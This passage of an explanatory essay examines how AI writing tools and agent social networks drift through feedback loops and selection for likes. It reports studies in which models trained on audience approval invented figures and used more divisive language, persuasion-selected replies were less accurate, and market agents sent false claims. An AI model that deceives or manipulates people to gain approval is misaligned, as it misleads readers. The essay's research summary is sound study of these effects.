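The pull towards a model's default style can cancel exaggeration, and it can remain even after a person tries to edit it out. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit model-written drafts for tasks where their personal style mattered to them. Editing made the drafts more like the participants' unassisted writing, but they were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own.

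The same arithmetic can combine exaggeration with the pull toward the model's defaults. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that the model's expectations count for as much as ten posts and the prompt contains 30. Each turn, the pull reduces a trait the model would never show by default to three quarters of its strength. Exaggeration by a factor of 1.2 brings that up to 0.9, so the trait fades even if the tool writes everything. The trait would grow only if the exaggeration factor exceeded 1.33. With 100 posts in the prompt, the pull leaves about 91% of the trait's strength, so exaggeration of 1.2 gives a combined factor of about 1.09 and the trait grows. On these assumptions, giving a tool more samples protects a trait from fading but also makes runaway exaggeration more likely.

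A model is likely to exaggerate traits that are frequent in the samples, easy to name and typical of a recognisable kind of person. Partisan slogans meet these conditions, and a catchphrase or a habit of ending on a joke might too. A written style profile could strengthen the effect because it turns habits into rules.

The model's default style is more likely to override a writer's less conspicuous traits, such as a wide vocabulary or an uneven sentence rhythm. It is also more likely to override a habit of avoiding something. A model that tends to use hashtags may add them even after seeing thirty posts without any, because nothing in those posts refers to hashtags. A trait should grow fastest when the model's default and the user's samples share it, because both push the output in the same direction. An account could therefore become more partisan while its wording becomes plainer.

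A long context can also move a model away from its default. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on records of long coding sessions and found that 17 shifted by at least 0.3 on its rating scale, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. A single reminder of the intended style largely restored it. But another model, Claude, had generated the session text used in this comparison. The study didn't test all 23 models on their own accumulated text, which would have been closer to a writing tool's situation.

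### A year on Chirper.ai

Social networks where AI agents run every account show what happens over months of posting. Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023, resembles X. Each agent starts with a "backstory", a prompt that describes its character, and decides for itself when to post, reply or follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents had a memory of their past posts and actions, so their output could influence what they wrote next.

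New accounts wrote posts that resembled their backstories to some extent, but the resemblance declined over time in both vocabulary and meaning, even though every prompt reserved space for the backstory. Some popular subjects had little connection to the backstories, including a campaign for AI rights that involved 1,833 agents and began in the platform's first month.

The style changed too. Hashemi and Macy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 100 random posts from each day, and its AI-authorship scores rose over the year. This could reflect a drift towards a model's default style, although exaggeration could also make text easier to detect.

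Hashemi and Macy attribute the changes mainly to social influence. Accounts that followed one another became more alike the longer they were connected, including 4,805 accounts that never had a backstory. An agent that remembers its own posts and reads its neighbours' posts could drift because of either, and the study has no comparison group of agents without memory. New accounts may also begin by introducing themselves, which would make their first posts unusually close to their backstories.

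The software wasn't constant either. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes Chirper as running on ChatGPT and gradually refining each account's character. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers almost the same year as Hashemi and Macy's study, reports that the agents ran on a pool of different models. A change in that pool could alter the style of thousands of accounts without any feedback loop. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive, not causal.

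They found toxic language on the platform but didn't establish a trend in it. About 31% of agents published at least one post that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, a lower threshold than the 0.6 used in the study of X users. That figure covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether agents that began mildly hostile became more so.

### Moltbook and the problem of memory

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Meta bought it on March 10, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found no visible break in posting around that date. Researchers have studied Moltbook far more than Chirper, but it is less like a writing tool because its agents may see little of their own past work.

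Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected OpenClaw, the software that most of the agents run on. It keeps memory files, but posts an agent reads during a session are not kept unless the agent explicitly saves them. For one representative agent, the prompt held about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, identity files and other standing material before any live posts from the site were added. A typical post is about 200 tokens. The share of such a prompt that consists of the agent's own output is unknown and probably small.

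An agent can still create a loop by editing its identity file, the description of its character that goes into every prompt. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that some owners let agents edit this file, and cites documented cases of personality drift and hostile behaviour. A writing tool that updated its own style profile from its own posts would work in a similar way.

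In the first large study of change on the site, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found little change in individual accounts. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average meaning of the earlier half of its posts with that of the later half. The averages moved modestly, in no common direction, and least for the agents that posted most. Agents with few posts could show a difference by chance, because each half could contain as few as five posts.

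*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) measured the distance in meaning between posts by the same agent and found that it shrank in each of the first four weeks. The distance averaged 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for comparable Reddit authors. The agents' distance fell by 0.013 a week, which adds up to about a tenth of their average over four weeks. The Reddit authors' distance didn't shrink.

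The two findings are compatible because an account can keep the same average subject while its posts cluster more tightly around it. For example, a writer who covers food, travel and politics might gradually drop the occasional post about sport. A feedback loop would cause this kind of narrowing, but so could other things. An agent might try many subjects when it first joins and then settle into the forums that best fit its instructions.

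Changes in a whole community are even harder to interpret, because a forum's style could change with its membership even if no agent changes how it writes. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook forums over 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in eight. But none of those 12 showed a significant rise in similarity among agents active for at least ten weeks. Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer.

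Changes to Moltbook's instructions abruptly changed what its agents posted about. The agents regularly download a checklist of tasks from the platform. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared activity before and after six changes to the platform's instruction files. A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum cut such posts there by 83%. Eleven days later, the platform loosened its rules on following other agents and added a verification test, and cryptocurrency's share of the forum rose from 15% to 53% within a week. A reader who saw only the posts might mistake either change for drift.

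Those changes hardly affected the agents' tone. The agents stayed flattering and used much the same vocabulary in every forum throughout the 40 days, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the underlying models. The researchers also classified 27.6% of about 2.5 million posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten accounts wrote a fifth of that material. As on Chirper, these are totals, so they don't show whether individual accounts became more toxic.

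*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some Moltbook posts may come from people imitating agents and that one person may control several accounts. An agent's owner can also rewrite its identity file or switch its model at any time. Without records of those changes and of each prompt's contents, researchers can't isolate the effect of an agent's own posts on its later ones.

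### The lack of a long-run study of writing tools

The most direct evidence would come from a study that followed users of a personal writing tool for months while the tool learned from posts it had written. A search of preprints (papers shared online before peer review) posted since June 2025 found no such study. Companies may have run such studies without publishing them.

Research on personalised writing mostly tests how well a tool imitates a person on the first attempt, as in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*. The study by Baumler and colleagues adds a person who edits the drafts, but it doesn't return the edited versions to the tool as new samples. Estimates of how fast a real account would drift, or whether exaggeration would outweigh the default style, therefore rely on evidence from other systems and assumed values such as the 1.2 used above.

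## How does favouring popular posts steer the loop?

Neutral drift and exaggeration can change an account even if nobody likes its posts. Many tools also take likes into account when selecting samples, which reweights the mix of post types. Each round multiplies a post type's share by how often its posts are chosen as the next samples, relative to the average post, so even a slight advantage compounds.

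### A 60% advantage over 12 rounds

Suppose 10% of the posts a tool learns from are provocative and the rest are plain. To choose samples for the next round, the tool repeatedly draws two posts at random and keeps the one with more likes. When it draws one of each kind, the provocative post has more likes 60% of the time. The tool copies the posts it keeps without exaggerating them.

Let *q* be the provocative share. With probability *q*², both posts in a pair are provocative, so the winner is too. With probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), the pair has one of each, and the provocative post wins 60% of those contests. The share in the next round, *q′*, is therefore

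*q′* = *q*² + 0.6 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 1.2*q* − 0.2*q*²

Dividing by *q* gives the multiplier, 1.2 − 0.2*q*. While provocative posts are rare, almost all their opponents are plain, so the provocative share grows by nearly 20% a round. Growth slows as provocative posts spread, because they face each other more often.

| Round | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative share | 10% | 19% | 33% | 53% | 71% | 85% | 93% |

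Readers' taste stays the same. They still prefer the plain post in four out of ten mixed pairs, but by round 24 few plain posts remain.

If each round replaces a window of 30 posts and the tool publishes five posts a week, 12 rounds take 72 weeks. With a weaker advantage of 55%, the provocative type needs about 23 rounds to reach half, and with 52% it needs about 55 rounds, or more than six years.

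Chance still matters in a window this small. If three of the 30 posts are provocative, a standard approximation from population genetics gives provocative posts roughly a 70% chance of eventually taking over the window, compared with 10% under neutral drift.

Posts the writer produces without the tool hold the process back, as they did with exaggeration. Suppose 10% of these posts are provocative, and all of them, provocative or not, enter the tool's material regardless of how many likes they got.

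| Own-output share | Provocative share after 12 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 71% | 16% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% | 55% |
| 100% | 53% | 100% |

A writer who adds two unaided posts for every five from the tool, so that the tool writes 71% of the posts, would hardly notice the effect of favouring popular posts. If the writer added only one for every nine from the tool (90%), the account would become mostly provocative.

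### Selection as hidden preference training

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, with image generators in mind. Services such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of those picks, so a model later trained on it learns from what users chose.

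In their model, the generator produces *K* candidates, and each has a reward *r*, a number for how much users like it. The user picks a candidate with probability proportional to *e*^*r*. A 60% advantage corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41, because *e*^0.41 is about 1.5, and 1.5 out of 2.5 is 60%. If the next model copies the picked items perfectly, the probability of producing item *x* changes from *p*(*x*) to

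*p′*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

where *H*(*x*) is *K* times the average chance that *x* wins against *K* − 1 rivals from the same model. With two candidates and two types of post, *H* is the multiplier from the worked example.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*^*r* rises every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the worked example, the provocative share gains 1.8 percentage points when it starts a round at 10%, 5 points when it starts at 50%, and less than one point when it starts at 95%. The loop improves fastest while posts still differ in appeal, but it eventually removes those differences. The variance then vanishes, and only the types with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another.

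In this theory, a type of post that the first model never produced cannot come to dominate, even if readers would have liked it. A real language model can produce new types by chance, so the posts in a real loop might keep getting more rewarding after those in the theoretical loop had stopped improving.

The process is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. That method maximises a reward based on people's ratings, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that when the number of candidates is very large, *t* rounds of picking and copying give the same result as this training with a penalty weight of 1/*t*, so the equivalent penalty gets weaker with each round. A vendor that feeds popular posts back into its tool is therefore doing something close to this training, even if it has never built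 a reward model.

More candidates also speed up the change. With a very large number of candidates, the odds of a provocative post in the worked example would rise by half each round, and provocative posts would pass 50% in six rounds instead of 12.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the image was to show an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

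A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward favoured no class by design, but the classes still became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some of them. Likes could work in the same way. The loop can produce shorter or angrier posts without readers wanting them, as long as such posts tend to collect more likes for some other reason.

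When the team mixed in real photographs, two for every generated image, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Their theorem for such mixtures guarantees that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data only if the share of generated data is below a limit, which is half when users choose between two candidates and a quarter when they choose among four.

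### When the audience changes too

The reward above is fixed, but readers get used to what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the audience's preferences move towards the model's output.

They describe each post by a list of features, such as how formal or humorous it is, and the audience by a matching list of preferences, *w*. A post's reward *r* measures how well the two lists agree, from −1 to 1. The audience picks post *k* from the candidates with probability

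*e*^(*τr*ₖ) / (sum of *e*^(*τr*) over all the candidates)

The number *τ* sets how sharply the audience discriminates. At zero it picks at random, and at high values it nearly always picks the best match. The model and the audience then update in turn. With *a* for the own-output share and *p*_ref for the reference data, the material from outside the loop, the equations are

*p′*(*x*) = (1 − *a*) × *p*_ref(*x*) + *a* × *p*(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

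*w′* = (1 − *β*) × *w* + *β* × (average features of the new output)

where *β* is the speed at which the audience adapts.

With no reference data (*a* = 1), any type of post can become the only one the model produces and the one the audience has come to prefer. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens to a type with a large enough head start, and that all other types shrink towards zero by at least a constant factor per round. They call this "winner lock-in". Early accidents could therefore permanently lock two accounts with the same potential readers into different styles.

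The proof assumes a very large head start, in which the type already makes up more than three quarters of the output and the audience is already close to preferring it. The theorem doesn't establish that a 10% minority would win, though the experiments show that it can. Lock-in also fails between types that the audience can't tell apart, because selection has no effect on them and their shares change by neutral drift.

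Reference data can remove the dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop has a single stable outcome, which it reaches from any start, whenever

*a* × (*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1

*L*ₚ is an upper limit on how strongly a change in the model's output can affect the next round, and *L*_w is the same limit for a change in the audience. *L*ₚ equals 2*e*^(2*τ*)(2 + *e*^(2*τ*)), and *L*_w equals 2*τe*^(4*τ*). For an audience that prefers one type 60% of the time (*τ* of about 0.41), the condition holds only if the own-output share is below 3.7%, which means a writer would need more than 130 unaided posts for every five from the tool.

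That requirement is far stricter than necessary, because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. At the sharpness used in the main experiments (*τ* = 5), the formula would allow only about one image in ten billion to be generated, but in practice the loop was stable with one in ten.

The CIFAR-10 experiments ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images, a simulated audience selected 5,000, and the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 images that mixed selected and real ones. When the audience initially wanted airplanes and the training set contained no real images, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. Cats came to dominate when the audience wanted cats. When 90% of the training images were real, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. When half were real, airplanes settled at around 50% of the output, still far above their starting share.

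This simulated audience was much more decisive than most readers. At *τ* = 5, it would choose an airplane over another image more than 99% of the time. Wei and colleagues also tried *τ* = 1, at which the audience would still choose the airplane about 73% of the time, and the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. According to the equations, airplanes should have made up more than half of the images within three rounds. Fine-tuned models evidently respond to selection more slowly than the theory assumes, so the worked example's 12 rounds may be too few for a tool that learns by fine-tuning. It is unknown whether tools that put popular posts straight into the prompt respond faster.

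The team repeated the test with text, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and AG News, a collection of news items on world affairs, sport, business and science. When the audience preferred sport and there was no reference data, sport exceeded 90% of the output by round ten. Reference data again steadied the mix, but the results were less consistent. GPT-2 produced an uneven mix of topics even when it trained only on balanced real news, and the proportions fluctuated from round to round.

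The paper uses writing style only as a worked example, with five styles (formal, casual, poetic, technical and humorous) and an audience that mostly prefers casual writing. Casual text gets a reward of 0.99, poetic text 0.04 and technical text 0.02, so poetic and technical writing die out.

The choice of reference data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four image classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) above 8% each while the audience wanted airplanes. When half the training set was an even mix of real images, all four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. They ended between 8.4% and 11.3% when real images made up only a third of the set but came almost entirely from those four classes. In the news test, the same approach left world news at 14%, just below the 15% target. For a writer, a few old posts chosen to preserve habits at risk of disappearing might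 help more than a larger random selection.

### Selecting for quality instead of familiarity

Selecting posts by a standard other than popularity could preserve things that neutral copying loses. Riis examines this in a second theorem, about programs that learn from public text and publish more of it.

He distinguishes two kinds of publication rule. Under a descriptive rule, the programs publish whatever matches the existing text, even if they deliberate before writing. Under a normative rule, they check their output against a standard such as quality, correctness or novelty. A mathematician who publishes only valid proofs follows a normative rule.

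The theorem concerns structure that spans long stretches of text. Suppose a program can process only three symbols at a time. Riis calls a text shallow if its three-symbol stretches are enough to reproduce all its statistics. A joke that depends on a detail from the opening line would have deeper structure. He proves that descriptive publication can settle only on shallow text. Normative publication can keep deeper structure indefinitely, provided the standard requires structure that a short-range rule cannot produce.

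Riis measures the difference as the average number of extra bits someone would need to encode a block of text if they wrongly assumed a short-range rule had produced it. In his example, the text uses five possible symbols, the programs learn from three symbols at a time, and each block is five symbols long. After 40 rounds, the difference was below 0.00001 bits in the descriptive loop. In the normative loop, it settled at 2.57 bits. The theoretical maximum is 2 × log₂5, or about 4.64 bits, because each of the two symbols beyond the three-symbol window can add at most log₂5 bits.

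In each round of the normative loop in this example, 80% of the new text came from a fixed outside pattern that contained the deeper structure. A short-range rule had generated the starting text, so the structure that the loop maintained came from the outside pattern, not the original text. The result shows that a good enough standard can maintain structure, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reviewer or a crowd of readers provides such a standard.

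Ranking posts by likes applies a standard, but readers can like a post without noticing whether its argument holds together from beginning to end. When that happens, the ranking does nothing to preserve that coherence. Riis himself warns that in open-ended prose, which can't be checked the way a proof can, selection may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences.

### A small account's top posts are partly luck

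So far the audience's choices have been somewhat random but plentiful. Most accounts offer much less evidence, and in a small account the same difference in taste has less effect on which posts are selected. Suppose plain posts get five likes on average and provocative ones get six. If readers decide independently, the provocative post comes out ahead in about 62% of pairs, counting ties as half. With averages of 500 and 600, it would come out ahead in about 99.9%.

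Real counts are more erratic than that, because readers' decisions aren't independent. A few early shares can bring many more. According to *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), when different people uploaded the same photo to Facebook, typically one or a few uploads attracted many reshares and the rest very few. In an experiment reported in *How many others have shared this?* (2022), showing people how many others had liked or shared a post also made its success harder to predict from its features.

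*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes success as a mixture of skill, which covers everything stable about a post and its author, and luck, which is the remaining randomness. If a perfect predictor could explain a fraction *R*² of the variance in success, luck accounts for the other 1 − *R*². The paper's best model for predicting how widely posts would spread on Twitter explained less than half the variance, even though its inputs included how identical content had performed before.

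Some of the unexplained variance could be skill that the model failed to capture. But luck may play an even larger part within one account. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study in which an author's past success was by far the best predictor, and the post's content added almost nothing. That predictor can't distinguish between posts by the same author.

Suppose a writer's last 30 posts averaged 20 likes and the top five averaged 45. If 40% of the variance in likes reflects the posts themselves, five new posts with exactly the same appeal as the top five should average about 30 likes, which is the original 20 plus 40% of the 25-like lead. The other 15 likes were luck, which imitating those posts won't reproduce.

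The tool also copies whatever else the lucky posts had in common. Suppose ten of the 30 posts mention the writer's dog, which has no effect on likes. There is still a 19% chance that at least three of the top five mention it. With ten such features, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one appears in most of the top five is 88%. A tool that builds a style profile from those five posts could easily list dogs as a reason for the writer's success.

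Later results may not correct the mistake. Once most new posts mention the dog, the tool has few posts without the dog for comparison. If it retrieves the account's most popular posts of all time, a post that did well by luck can also stay in the prompt for years while its imitations get ordinary numbers of likes. Comparing the average likes of posts with and without a feature would be more reliable than copying the most popular ones, because it would use all 30 posts.

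Choosing top posts also speeds up neutral drift, because it shrinks the sample. If readers are indifferent to a habit found in three of the 30 posts, it has a 57% chance of being absent from the top five. A tool that used all 30 would still learn from those three posts. Noisy likes therefore make the loop depend more on chance and less on what the audience prefers.

### Are popular posts simply better?

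There is a good case for using engagement to guide the loop. Writers publish because they want readers, and they learned from audience reactions long before software did. A post that many people liked is probably clearer or more interesting, on average, than one they ignored. A loop that repeats what worked could make a dull account worth following, and the writer may be glad to lose some of the habits it removes.

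Writers who use AI seem to gain some engagement. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. Among posts by the same author, an AI score 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 over time gained 5.6% in engagement per post, while those whose average fell by at least 0.1 lost 6.4%.

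The study also suggests what a tool would learn from popular posts. A post twice as long as its author's other posts received 24% more engagement, and one with a link received 17% less. Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them. Length, links and a few other measured features accounted for 92% of the association between AI writing and engagement. Posts with a more positive tone also did better, so favouring popular posts on LinkedIn might make an account more cheerful instead of more provocative.

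Some of these lessons might not help readers. A longer post may explain its subject better, but leaving out links makes claims harder to check, and asking for comments raises the comment count without improving the post. The figures are also observational. Authors may use AI more for posts they care about, and LinkedIn's ranking system may cause part of the penalty on links.

The gains are small compared with how widely reactions and comments vary between posts. The median post had 66 reactions and five comments, while posts in the top 1% each had at least 5,074 reactions and comments combined. A tool that copied only the most popular posts would be learning from posts whose success probably owed a lot to luck.

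Favouring popular posts can also promote things that neither the writer nor the reader wants. People often click on posts they say they would rather not see, and in experiments, language models trained on audience approval became less accurate. According to the mathematics of Ferbach and colleagues, the loop would raise the average by removing variety even if every popular post were better. That may suit someone who sells one product to one kind of customer, but a researcher whose colleagues rely on the least popular posts would lose useful work because likes don't measure its usefulness.

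### Which assumptions matter most

The effect depends largely on whether the score measures what the writer wants, as it did when Salemi and colleagues scored outputs by how closely they resembled the user's real text. People can also manipulate scores. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated this and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. Someone who bought likes for certain posts, or organised a group to like them, could steer a writing tool in a similar way.

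The models above also assume that the whole audience shares one preference. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) alternated at random between several preferences. They prove that if the preferences are distinct enough and each has enough influence, the loop settles on a mixture that serves all of them, even without real data. On CIFAR-10, they measured variety by entropy, which would be 2.30 if all ten classes were equally common. It was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five.

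The balance between preferences mattered. When two preferences had a 40–60 split, the entropy was 0.79, but at 30–70 it was 0.04, almost as low as with a single preference. A writer with two groups of readers, one twice the size of the other, could therefore still lose the posts that the smaller group likes. The preferences also have to differ enough. When Falahati and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for two target lengths, the further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths of its texts stayed.

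According to Wei and colleagues, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) shows that when several tools learn from one another, their interactions can strengthen, weaken or even reverse the effect of well-meant selection. This would apply to a writer whose tool also copies other people's popular posts.

Finally, readers may get bored. Wei and colleagues assume that people come to like what they see often, which reinforces the winner. Suppose instead that provocative posts win 60% of mixed pairs when they are very rare, and that this falls steadily to 40% as they become nearly universal. Their share would then settle at half, where they win as often as they lose. Selection would keep both types of post in the account, but only if the tool kept updating its choices from recent results instead of copying its most popular posts of all time.

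## What happens when language models are trained on audience response?

Favouring popular posts fills an account with more of whatever its readers respond to. Researchers and companies have trained language models on likes from simulated readers, clicks on real adverts, and people's ratings of a chatbot's replies. The trained models usually got slightly more approval, but some also made more false claims or picked up empty habits that happened to attract approval.

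### Training for simulated likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes the experiment most like a social media writing tool. El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

The social media task used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two posts about each article. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 readers with different biographies, who each commented on both posts and liked one. The sample biographies in the paper describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

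El and Zou kept the post that most readers chose, discarded the other, and fine-tuned the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model only on the winning posts and the reasoning it had written before them. Text feedback also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Both methods used a single pass through the data.

Both methods made the posts more popular with the simulated readers. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of contests, and Llama's in 52.4%. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the posts, speeches and pitches for five problems. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged.

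| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with numbers missing from the article ("disinformation") | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Speeches with numbers missing from the biography | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
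| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Speeches with populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Sales pitches that could mislead buyers | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The prompts for all three tasks included instructions to stay true to the source. For social media, the goal was to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". These instructions didn't prevent the increases, although the untrained models sometimes violated them too.

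### How solid is the rise in false claims?

Training with text feedback nearly tripled Qwen's rate of invented numbers in social media posts. The paper's abstract reports this as a 188.6% increase, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama started with a much higher rate, and the same training lowered it by 29%.

El and Zou average the relative changes across both models and methods to get an increase of 71%. Averaging the rates gives a much smaller increase, from 4.7% before training to between 5.2% and 5.3% afterwards, because Qwen's large percentage increases started from low rates. Other relative figures are based on very few posts. Llama's 40% rise in unsafe encouragement, for instance, is a rise from ten to about 14 posts in 1,024.

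"Disinformation" is also a broader term than what GPT-4o checked for, which was numbers that the article didn't contain. That check would flag a correct figure from outside the article and miss a misquotation or a misleading omission. In the paper's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. When El and Zou labelled 20 posts by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18.

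A second set of experiments used a simulated audience whose members had only basic demographic details, such as age, education and income, and no biographies. With this audience, the rate of invented numbers in social media posts rose only for Qwen under text feedback. Across both audiences, the rate rose in three of the eight combinations of model, method and audience, and fell in five.

Populist language in speeches increased in all eight cases. Before training, one speech called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Misleading sales pitches also increased in all eight cases, but four of the increases were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the check. The study therefore gives better evidence that audience approval favours divisive language than that it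 favours false numbers.

After text feedback, both models invented numbers in roughly 5% of their posts, whichever audience had trained them. GPT-4o-mini played every reader, and its feedback may have favoured a certain amount of numerical detail, which could have moved both models towards that level. Readers not played by GPT-4o-mini could lead to a different rate.

The experiment also lacks a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen posts, which would help separate the effect of the readers' choices from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning alone can be harmful. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), models became less truthful after fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and declined similarly after fine-tuning on Reddit posts. El and Zou's models trained on their own writing, so they may have avoided that decline.

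*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compares the engagement, but not the accuracy, of a model fine-tuned on the most-liked comments and one fine-tuned on random comments. The first scored 7.25 for engagement and the second scored 2.20. These scores appear to be predictions, not counts of real likes.

Competition can also lead language models to make false claims without further training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents running rival businesses sent each other 2,583 emails. A classifier judged 12.6% of the emails misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when they were low on stock or had just received one. These emails became less common as the simulation went on.

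### Do real audiences reward the same things?

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. For each of 49 products, they paired a pitch by the untrained Llama model with one by the version trained on text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers.

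The paper gives a p-value of 0.00016, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no preference. The calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them and 19 people judged each pair, so the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

The test shows that training on simulated customers can produce pitches that real ones like. It can't show whether buyers reward deception, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches as misleading. At that rate, only one or two of the 49 would be misleading, so people must have preferred most of the others for a different reason. The test also covered only sales. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and might penalise fabricated claims, which simulated readers may not do.

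A much larger study, which trained for changes of opinion instead of likes, measured accuracy with a real audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion by language models with 76,977 UK adults. In one experiment, Llama models wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. Choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

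The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims. The selected replies contained about one extra factual claim per conversation, and a model that tries to add claims may get more of them wrong. When the team told a model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Something similar could explain the invented numbers in *Moloch's Bargain*. Readers may like specific detail, and a model that runs out of true details may supply false ones.

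Training models to copy persuasive text had a different effect from using a reward model to pick replies. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The models' persuasiveness barely changed, but their share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. Some of those conversations probably came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating it. Even so, a tool that imitates popular posts could affect accuracy differently from one that scores its drafts for predicted popularity.

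### Meta's training on clicks

Meta trained an ad-writing model called AdLlama on the reactions of Facebook users (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). An advertiser enters some text, AdLlama suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which ones to run.

The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers try several texts with the same image and target audience. People had written all of these texts. The team built about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other, and used them to train a reward model. For an ad *x* and a text *y*, the reward model gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*), such that

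probability that *y*₁ beats *y*₂ = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

Ferbach and colleagues use the same rule in their theory of selection when a user chooses between two candidates.

The reward model picked the better text in 57% of pairs it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is that click counts are noisy. The team required at least 2,000 views per text, which gives about 62 clicks at a click-through rate of 3.1%. Two equally good texts would typically differ by about 11 clicks through luck alone. Millions of pairs can average out this noise, but a writer with 200 posts on different subjects doesn't have comparable data.

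Reinforcement learning then adjusted the ad-writing model to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL − *α* × length(*y*)

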